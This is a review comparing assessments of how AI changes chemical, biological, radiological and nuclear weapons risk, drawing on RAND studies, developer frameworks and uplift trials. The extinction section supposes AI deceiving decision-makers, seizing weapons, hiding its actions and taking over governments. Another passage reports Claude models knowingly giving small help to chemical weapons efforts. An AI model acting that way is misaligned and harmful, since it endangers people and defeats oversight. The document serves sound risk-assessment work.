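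The result also partly reflects the chatbots' safeguards. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. Chatbot B was more willing to answer, but it was slow and its users had to check what it told them. One team was pleased with chatbot B's help but received the lowest score of the 12, which is a reason to be wary of studies that ask users how helpful a model was.

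The experiment covered only planning, and laboratory work would probably have been harder. Mouton and colleagues note that biological attacks are rare among terrorist attacks. A database covering 50 years lists 209,706 terrorist attacks, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, were biological. Those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each.

The RAND study weakened the case that chatbots were already making biological attacks more likely in 2023. But RAND did not run the same experiment with nuclear or chemical scenarios, so the study gives no basis for ranking the three kinds of weapon by how much chatbots helped.

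### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Brent and McKelvey reach a very different conclusion about newer models in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on 31 December 2025. They argue that safety assessments give false reassurance because they rely on poor benchmarks and the assumption that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge.

Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They use these cases to list what a technical project needs to succeed, including acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can explain every item on the list in words.

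Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from made-to-order DNA. They think such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They want better benchmarks, but conceded in an earlier version of the paper that it might already be too late for those to make much difference.

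The bomb-maker shows that a determined individual can do difficult practical work. But explosives are not alive, and many of the experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed stressed how unpredictable biology is. The conversations with the models also tested whether the instructions were accurate, not whether a novice could follow them. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes an important gap between models' scores on biology benchmarks and real laboratory ability. Developers' later uplift trials address this question more directly.

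The two RAND papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both could be right about the models they tested. Mouton and colleagues asked whether a chatbot offered anything beyond what the internet does, so a chatbot that gave accurate guidance already available online would show little benefit. They also used older models, one of which refused many questions.

Brent and McKelvey do not discuss nuclear weapons, but their argument would affect the ranking. Every kind of weapon takes some practical skill to make. If AI can replace much of that skill, getting materials becomes the main remaining barrier, and that is much harder for nuclear weapons. Biological weapons would then rank even further above nuclear weapons as an AI risk.

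Several of RAND's other AI projects concern biology. *BioTIER* mentions a RAND tool for scoring the risk of modified organisms and an index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of the risks from biological AI tools. RAND has also studied whether AI agents could let people without specialist training use biological AI tools. These projects suggest that RAND gives biology a high priority, though they may also reflect what clients wanted to fund.

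### Could AI cause human extinction?

RAND's 2025 paper *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* compared nuclear and biological dangers directly, but it addressed the unusual question of whether AI could kill every human being. The researchers did not assess whether AI would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They tried to disprove it by working through three dangers that people often see as existential threats: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

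The RAND researchers judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Vermeer argues that people would probably survive even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could build AI into launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The team did not rule these out, but concluded that the resulting war would leave survivors.

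The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable.

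The third route was geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the Earth uninhabitable, though ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough. The researchers called this a "true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

For any of these routes, an AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

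Nuclear war ranks last here for a different reason than in most other assessments. The International AI Safety Report and OpenAI stress how hard it is to obtain fissile material. Vermeer ranks nuclear war last even assuming that AI could launch every existing warhead, because some people would survive. On this measure, a war that killed billions would rank below a pandemic that killed everyone, no matter how much more likely the war was. The ranking is therefore of little use for comparing terrorist threats or deciding which catastrophe is most likely.

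Assessing each route separately may also understate the importance of nuclear weapons. The researchers suggested that an attacker could combine methods, for example by launching nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

Critics of the report object that a highly capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. Failing to find a workable plan is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the AI is better at planning than the researchers. Another objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. It could first take control of governments, which might surrender after relatively few deaths, and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. If so, nuclear weapons could matter much more than RAND's ranking suggests, because the threat of a few explosions might make a government surrender.

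RAND deliberately asked a narrow question. Its finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors does not mean that it considers such a war tolerable, and Vermeer's recommendations include reducing the number of nuclear weapons.

### AI's effect on existing catastrophes

A year earlier, another RAND team (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that the ecological damage "could result in human extinction". The 2025 team thought extinction unlikely even if every warhead exploded. RAND therefore has no settled view on how bad the worst nuclear war would be.

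Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring the government to assess catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security commissioned RAND's review. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. Willis and colleagues concluded that AI "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", and they named nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as examples. They did not say which of these risks AI would worsen most, and their summary of findings gives no figure for its effect on any of them. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence for estimating it.

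If AI amplifies existing risks, its effect depends on how large those risks are. Willis and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk of an engineered one. Someone who thinks nuclear war is likely could therefore rank it as the top AI risk, even if AI increases that risk by only a small proportion.

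This review also covers a broader range of nuclear dangers than most AI companies do, including war between countries that already have nuclear weapons. The companies mostly ask whether a model could help someone build one.

### Bajema and Zarka's comparison of weapon types

Natasha Bajema and Mara Zarka compared AI's likely effects on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction, sponsored their year-long study. The paper is dated September 2025, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released it in January 2026.

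Bajema and Zarka reviewed published research, interviewed specialists, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions. Most of the core nuclear questions received 20 to 42 responses each, compared with 29 to 53 for biology and 17 to 34 for chemistry. Most respondents were from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka favoured experts who advise governments because they considered much of the existing literature speculative.

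The researchers followed each weapon through five stages: research, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, conversion into a usable weapon, and delivery. An attacker has to complete all five, so help with one stage may make little difference. They mainly argue that AI is most useful where the work is already digital and good data is plentiful. For example, biologists can store and edit a genome on a computer, whereas producing plutonium requires physical work.

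| Weapon | Where AI helps | What it cannot replace | Who gains most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Simulating designs, making manufacturing more efficient | Fissile material and experience of assembling weapons | States new to nuclear weapons, more than established nuclear powers | "Efficiency, Not Accessibility" |
| Biological | Early research and design | Laboratory skill and the work of keeping organisms alive and effective | Scientists who lack weapons knowledge, and state programmes | "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles" |
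| Chemical | Designing agents, finding ingredients and ways around controls | Safe handling, production skill and large amounts of ingredients | People with some background in chemistry | "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution" |

Bajema and Zarka come close to the usual order, though they do not clearly rank biological weapons above chemical ones. They write that AI may not transform the development of nuclear weapons as dramatically as that of biological or chemical weapons. Their reasons include the familiar one about fissile material, but they also stress that secrecy about weapon design leaves AI with less data to learn from. They expect commercial AI to overlap with weapons work far more in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear sector.

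The secrecy that protects nuclear designs could also weaken. Bajema and Zarka warn that if governments digitise more weapons information as they bring AI into nuclear work, hackers could use AI to steal it. A country that obtained this information could use AI to improve its own designs, though it would still need fissile material.

Across all three weapon types, the experts mostly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", which would help people who already had skills and resources more than it would help novices. Many interviewees thought that someone who needed AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice. If they are right, capability thresholds based on help for novices overlook the people who would gain most. Brent and McKelvey would disagree, because they think models can already supply much of the missing guidance.

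The experts thought the most immediate risks were in planning attacks and spreading disinformation. Even without a weapon, an attacker could cause panic with a false report of a disease outbreak, or fake a message during a nuclear crisis that could lead a government to misread its opponent.

### Is the focus on biology justified?

Bajema and Zarka accept that the risk from AI and biology is important, but argue that writers on the subject have exaggerated it by concentrating on what attackers could do and neglecting what they want to do. Information about causing biological harm has become easier to find over the past 30 years, yet few groups have tried to use it. Most attackers prefer methods they know will work, and guns and explosives are easier to obtain and control than biological weapons.

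This is a good reason to lower estimates of the biological risk, but it does not by itself change the ranking, because terrorists who prefer guns to biological weapons presumably also prefer them to nuclear weapons. The rarity of people who want to attack may also offer less protection if AI makes many more people capable of it. If, to use invented figures, one in a million people wants to release a pathogen, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 among 10,000 capable people and 1 among a million.

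Bajema and Zarka's stronger argument concerns existing nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states are testing or using AI in early warning and targeting, and a mistake could make a crisis worse. They consider this a possible risk, as consequential as the biological one. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report raised a similar concern about launch decisions, separately from its ranking of access to weapons. Bajema and Zarka's eight recommendations reflect this concern. Two deal specifically with nuclear risks, calling for international limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems and for stronger nuclear safeguards and export controls. Only one, on public health, is specifically about biological threats.

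Their survey is limited evidence for comparing weapons because respondents answered the sections that matched their expertise and interests, so different people rated different weapons. If biologists are generally more impressed by AI than nuclear engineers are, the results would show a larger effect on biological weapons even if there were no real difference. The paper summarises where respondents agreed but does not report average scores that would let readers compare the three weapons.

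The experts' judgements may also soon be out of date. Bajema and Zarka argue that novices gain little from AI, partly because public models tend to make things up, and they expect people to need less tacit knowledge if AI advances in science and robotics. Better models and robots could weaken their argument, but building a nuclear weapon would still require fissile material.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also treats biology as a special case. It warns that AI could spread dangerous abilities to more people and amplify the abilities of those who already have them, which makes it hard to apply the same rules to every weapon of mass destruction. Participants in its discussions said that tests of AI models were falling behind the models, and that tacit knowledge and unreliable biological data made the problem worse. OpenAI tracks biological threats but not nuclear ones partly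 because it can measure the biological threats, but these experts doubt that anyone is measuring them well.

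## Where do chemical and radiological weapons fall?

Most assessments group chemical weapons with biological ones and radiological weapons with nuclear ones, although the weapons in each pair differ considerably in how easy they are to make and how many people they could kill. Assessments that separate chemical from biological weapons usually rank chemical weapons lower, because a poison does not spread from person to person. Radiological weapons have no settled rank. Their materials are easier to get than those for a nuclear weapon, but the weapons are far less deadly, and few people have published tests of whether AI helps anyone build one.

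### Why biology ranks above chemistry

In a footnote to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it put biological tests ahead of chemical ones because of the "higher potential severity" of biological threats. Elsewhere in the framework, it warned that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known pathogens could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences.

Meta's thresholds reflect the same judgement. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a Meta programming model, describes two. The lower one covers "medium-impact" biological and chemical weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill. The higher one covers only high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people, so a model cannot reach it by helping with chemical weapons, however good that help is.

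Anthropic's upper threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but a chemical attack far more damaging than COVID-19 is hard to imagine, so in practice it is a biological threshold too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It did not rate chemical and biological weapons separately.

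### Can biology tests stand in for chemistry tests?

OpenAI also uses its biological results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category. The severity of biological threats is a good reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence that skill in biology predicts skill in chemistry. If the two skills can differ widely, OpenAI might miss a model that is weak in biology but strong in chemistry.

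AI risk assessments can treat chemical and radiological weapons differently. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compares Beam, its first openly released model, with 12 other open models. Reflection has separate risk categories for biological and chemical weapons, so it reports scores for each, but it has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons.

| Model | Chemical weapons knowledge | Advanced biology |
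|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% | 47.9% |
| Beam | 62.4% | 37.9% |
| For comparison | 25% by guessing | 14%, above the average for biologists with PhDs |

GLM-5.3 had the highest chemistry score of all the models, almost 16 points above Beam. Their biology scores were nearly identical, so no one could have told from those alone which model was better at chemistry.

Even so, a biology test would probably have flagged GLM-5.3, because all 13 models beat the experts' reference score on a separate test of laboratory work with human pathogens. The next two models in chemistry, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, each came top in at least one biology test. A general-purpose model that knows a lot of chemistry usually seems to know enough biology to be flagged, at least if the developer sets the threshold at the level of a typical expert.

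Amazon's trial gives more reason to doubt the indicator. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists whether the model taught as well as a teacher with a PhD. The specialists said it taught at least that well in 69% of chemical cases but only 19% of biological ones. They also put the average chance that a model-assisted chemical plan would cause mass casualties at 11% or more, well above the study's benchmark of 3%. The biological plans fell short of their own benchmark. Neither subject showed material uplift, so judging chemistry by the biology results would have given the right overall verdict but hidden the stronger chemical results. Some of the difference may come from the reviewers, because chemists judged the chemical plans and biologists judged the biological ones.

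Developers could also create a gap between a model's biology and chemistry skills by accident. Bengio and colleagues list excluding pathogen data from training as one way to make a model safer. This could lower the model's biology scores without affecting its chemistry, and OpenAI's indicator might miss such a model.

The indicator matters little for OpenAI's latest models, which are already rated High in both biology and chemistry. It matters more at the Critical level, where the tests OpenAI reported in September 2026 were all biological. A model could become very good at designing chemical agents without scoring any higher on those tests.

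A biology score is also a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a chemical request. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons efforts in tests where the models operated a computer. The finding does not show that the help would have been much use.

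### The state of chemistry testing

Separate chemistry tests would avoid the problem, but the existing ones are crude. Reflection's only chemistry benchmark consists of 408 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as synthesis, procurement and deployment. Its researchers did not let the models reason before answering, and recorded only which of the four letters each model gave the highest probability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the scores with random guessing but not with chemists' scores, so it is hard to know whether a score of 78% is worrying. For biology, Reflection used four knowledge tests with expert reference scores, two practical DNA design tasks, a set of 542 prompts to check refusals and a small trial with human participants.

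Other developers show a similar imbalance. Anthropic ran no automated chemistry tests in September 2026, and only one of the six knowledge tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* includes chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives chemistry more attention, with a separate task on hazardous chemical knowledge. It uses the same 408 questions, some of which may concern explosives, but also tests whether models recognise and refuse dangerous chemical requests when the wording is disguised.

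The law explains only part of the imbalance. Bengio and colleagues warn that a study of AI and weapons could break the treaty on biological weapons as well as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers can also use harmless substitutes in both fields. In chemistry, they can ask people to make a medicine instead of a poison. The shortage of chemical tests, which the International AI Safety Report lists as a gap in the evidence, therefore looks mostly like a choice about priorities.

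### The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022

One of the best-known early demonstrations of AI misuse in this field came from chemistry. In 2022, researchers modified a drug-discovery tool designed to make molecules less toxic so that it made them more toxic instead. Bengio and colleagues describe the changes as trivial.

The experiment produced only designs, so an attacker would still have had to obtain the ingredients, make the molecule and avoid being poisoned by it. A new molecule may not add much to the danger, because existing nerve agents are already deadly enough for a mass-casualty attack. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI can help experts invent chemical weapons than that it can help novices obtain them.

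It also shows a limit of testing only general-purpose models. A specialised drug-discovery tool may be no help in growing viruses, so no biology test would flag it. In 2022 a user needed some expertise to run such a tool. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have since added chat interfaces to chemical design software, and that AI agents can now operate specialised tools. A chatbot that is only moderately capable in chemistry could therefore give its user access to a much more capable chemical design tool.

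### When chemical weapons come first

Chemical weapons rank higher if the question is which attack is most likely. In 1995, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it had also tried to use biological weapons, with no known deaths. Its chemical weapons did more harm, although AI assessors usually rank chemical weapons second.

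The attack also shows why the assessments rank chemical weapons second. Aum released a nerve agent on crowded trains in one of the world's largest cities, yet the deaths were a tiny fraction of what a pandemic could cause. In the record of past plots that Gupta and colleagues used, chemical plots were the most common, but very few caused mass casualties.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of medium-sized open models, describes tests for the more likely attacks, in which a moderately sophisticated attacker tries to make a weapon at home. The tests cover chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. They exclude biological weapons, which usually rank first in risk assessments, because these need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are so hard to obtain and assemble.

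The Apertus developers tested versions of the model with its refusals removed. These produced realistic-looking recipes, but none had enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web. The developers still consider biological and nuclear tests important for the most advanced models. Their ranking depends on the attacker they had in mind, and would change for one with a well-equipped laboratory.

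### Radiological weapons are not small nuclear weapons

When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its lower category, it called radiological risks "related but distinct". It judged nuclear risks likely to be of "substantially greater severity". It decided to research them first and expected that work to inform its efforts on radiological weapons.

The judgement about severity is sound. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* explains that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. The ordinary explosive would do more harm than the radiation. The greater harm could be economic. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warns of significant social and economic damage, including the long-term closure of the contaminated area.

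OpenAI's reasons for the lower category fit radiological weapons much less well than nuclear ones. The main physical barrier it cites is the need for fissile material, which radiological weapons do not use. The National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024) points out that commonly used tools and equipment contain radioactive sources that would work in such a weapon. Obtaining a dangerous source is still difficult and risky, but an attacker would be trying to divert one already in civilian use, not to produce plutonium.

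Secrecy is also less of an obstacle to radiological research than to nuclear research, since Amazon ran a radiological trial with outside specialists and published the results. OpenAI could probably do the same, even if its nuclear research had to remain secret. Nuclear research may not be a good substitute, because knowing how to design a bomb is little help in understanding how someone might steal or spread a radioactive source.

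OpenAI could instead defend the lower category by pointing to severity. Most dirty bombs would harm far fewer people than the thousands required by its Preparedness Framework. To reach that framework's threshold for economic damage, an attacker would have to make a very valuable area unusable. A radiological attack could more easily reach the lower thresholds in the Frontier Governance Framework, but that document's upper capability tiers do not describe a radiological threat either.

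### Does anyone rank radiological threats separately?

Specialists' advice on radioactive sources is mostly about the material. The National Academies call for more work on technologies that could replace these sources, greater awareness of the risk and stronger security. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had a chatbot. In *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), the National Academies judge that terrorists are more likely to try to assemble an improvised nuclear or radiological device than to acquire and use a finished nuclear weapon. This judgment does not compare the likelihood of radiological devices with that of improvised nuclear ones, or estimate what AI adds to the threat.

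The best evidence on AI comes from the specialists who reviewed plans for Gupta and colleagues. Some had spent decades in technical jobs at nuclear reactors. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 68% of radiological cases and 26% of nuclear ones. Largely the same people judged both kinds of plans, so the gap is unlikely to come mainly from one panel being more generous.

Gupta and colleagues also set priorities for follow-up work, which in effect rank radiological weapons separately. They gave high priority to finding out why the model helped people write radiological plans from scratch. They gave medium priority to the main nuclear finding and low to medium priority to the separate chemical finding. Biological weapons appeared only in recommendations that also covered chemical and radiological weapons, and none of these had a priority above low to medium.

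This ranks problems to fix in one model, not dangers to the world, and the tasks were not equally hard. The radiological plans had to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, and the biological plans had to cause at least 100 serious infections. The nuclear plans only had to cover acquiring and smuggling material, not a weapon. The results are stronger evidence for treating radiological weapons as a separate risk than for ranking them first.

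Other assessments do not make clear where radiological weapons rank. The British government's 2023 annex names them without ranking them, and Bajema and Zarka's comparison of weapon types includes no separate conclusion about them. Developers may know more than they have published. OECD's *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reported in March that both companies were recruiting specialists in chemical, radiological and biological weapons.

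## How strong is the test evidence behind the ranking?

There is plenty of public test evidence for biology, little for chemistry, and almost none for nuclear and radiological weapons. In biology, AI helps novices a great deal in answering questions and writing plans, but in the largest laboratory trial it did not significantly increase the number who completed the work. The few public nuclear tests leave out much of what someone would need to know to build a weapon, so they cannot confirm the low nuclear ranking.

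### Biology questions and attack plans

The best-known biology result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems that come up in virus experiments. The biosecurity group SecureBio made the test so hard that expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities.

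A high score does not mean a model gives novices dangerous help. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that the Amazon model scored 29%, above the experts' average. But when people planned biological attacks with the model's help, it stayed below Amazon's threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much novices gain from such models. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so the participants were not getting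 all the help the models could give.

The comparison with experts is less reliable than the overall result. Only ten of the novices took the written and multiple-choice tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Anthropic has run several controlled trials on a task closer to an attack. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4.

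These trials had only eight to ten people in each group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI. It apparently counted only tests of recent models, because OpenAI had run a trial of GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students. That trial found at most a mild benefit, and RAND's study of models from 2023 found no significant benefit.

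Better models probably explain some of the difference between those results and Anthropic's. The trials also used different tasks and graders, and one of RAND's chatbots refused many questions that a version of Claude without safeguards would presumably have answered.

### Biology in the laboratory

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people, some of whom had Claude, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller barrier than many experts thought. But the procedures were fairly basic, and AI has little room to help with a task that most people can already do.

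*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. The five people in the AI group tended to do better than the other five, but with groups this small, the difference could easily have been chance.

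*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. It is probably the study that Anthropic and the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio co-sponsored through the Frontier Model Forum to follow up Anthropic's pilot.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The others could search the internet and watch videos.

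Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, according to the commentary *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% range for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

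The separate tasks also showed signs of a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI had no effect or made success less likely.

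The chat records help explain why doing well on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The more capable models released since mid-2025 may make fewer of these errors, so the trial is weak evidence about them.

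### British measurements of chemistry and biology

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the few measurements that cover both chemistry and biology. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models outscored the experts in biology in early 2024. By 2025 the best biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which would be roughly 61% of the available marks. The institute described chemistry as catching up quickly.

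It also found that models were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. They were less reliable at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that scientists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences online but had trouble putting them together in the right order.

In another study, people without scientific expertise wrote instructions for recreating a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate in the AI group, which is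 2.7 times as high.

This result is compatible with Active Site's, because it measures whether people can write workable instructions, while Active Site's measures whether they can carry out the work. Transformer also reports that in the UK institute's internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute has said it hopes to publish more of this work. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether those novices did better than people with only the internet.

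### One trial across all four weapons

Amazon's 2026 trial is the best public basis for comparing the four weapons, because Gupta and colleagues used a similar study design for each. Some participants spent six hours writing a plan with only a search engine, while others had the model from the start. Another group planned without the model and later spent four hours revising their plans with it. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which had involved AI.

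They also estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon or, for nuclear plans, the smuggled material. The table shows the lower of two average estimates, one from technical specialists and one from security specialists. Gupta and colleagues based the benchmarks on the record of past plots and nuclear thefts.

| Weapon | Estimated chance of delivery with AI | Benchmark | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
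| Chemical | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (material only) | 8% | 17% | No |

The benchmarks make the radiological result look more exceptional than it was. The radiological benchmark is only 7% because so few past radiological plots ended in an attack. The chemical plans would have exceeded it, and the biological plans would have roughly matched it.

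The finding of material uplift does not depend on these benchmarks, because it comes from comparing people with and without the model. But the result may have only narrowly met the threshold. Gupta and colleagues require improvement both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones, and they describe the radiological gain mainly in plans written from scratch. Elsewhere they call the result "slightly above" the threshold.

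The trial provides little evidence that the model helped more with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. It found no material uplift for either. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level only slightly more often in the nuclear cases, and that gap could be due to chance or to a difference between the two panels.

However, the comparison is limited because the nuclear task covered only acquiring and smuggling material, and its budget was $75,000, compared with $7,500 for each of the other three tasks. The nuclear result therefore provides no evidence about help with designing or building a bomb.

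Krishna and colleagues had reported the same pattern in January 2026, from a trial of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. The security research firm Nemesys Insights worked on both trials. The two papers may describe the same study, with participants counted differently, so one does not clearly confirm the other.

### Public nuclear and radiological tests

There are few other public tests of nuclear and radiological help. Gupta and colleagues list one earlier trial that included nuclear weapons, Anthropic's 2024 test of Claude 3 with 30 experts. It showed no significant uplift, but Gupta and colleagues give only a combined result for all the weapons it covered.

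The nine specialists who questioned OpenAI's o1 could look for dangerous knowledge, but measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who attempt the same task without the model.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives a fuller account of the company's nuclear testing. Deep research is a system that searches the internet and writes long answers. OpenAI tested it on two sets of nuclear and radiological questions. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other tested expert and tacit knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive.

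OpenAI concluded that its deep research system could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but cautioned that this conclusion was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information, so it could not assess some of the steps in developing a weapon. It wrote that a full assessment, including how countries secure nuclear and radiological material, would require working with the US Department of Energy.

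OpenAI reached a more worrying conclusion about biology in the same document. It listed six biology tests and wrote that several suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This supports OpenAI's ranking, but the biology and nuclear conclusions rest on very different evidence. A biology test can include the laboratory problems an attacker would face, while a nuclear test limited to unclassified information must leave out some of the equivalent problems.

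Google DeepMind also appears to have tested for all four threats. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and whose thresholds use the same terms as Google DeepMind's. But the question sets the paper names are mainly biological.

NNSA's findings from its tests of Anthropic's models remain secret.

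The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains why companies find these tests hard to design. After workshops with nuclear specialists, the forum concluded that developers need to understand realistic threats to write good tests and set thresholds, but secrecy keeps them from learning about those threats. It is also hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is dangerous by itself, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material.

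The forum suggests studying theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities instead of weapon design. This avoids some of the most secret subjects, though much information about facility security is also sensitive. In its paper, the forum identifies ways AI might help an attacker, such as combining scattered public information about a facility, but reports no tests of whether current models can do this.

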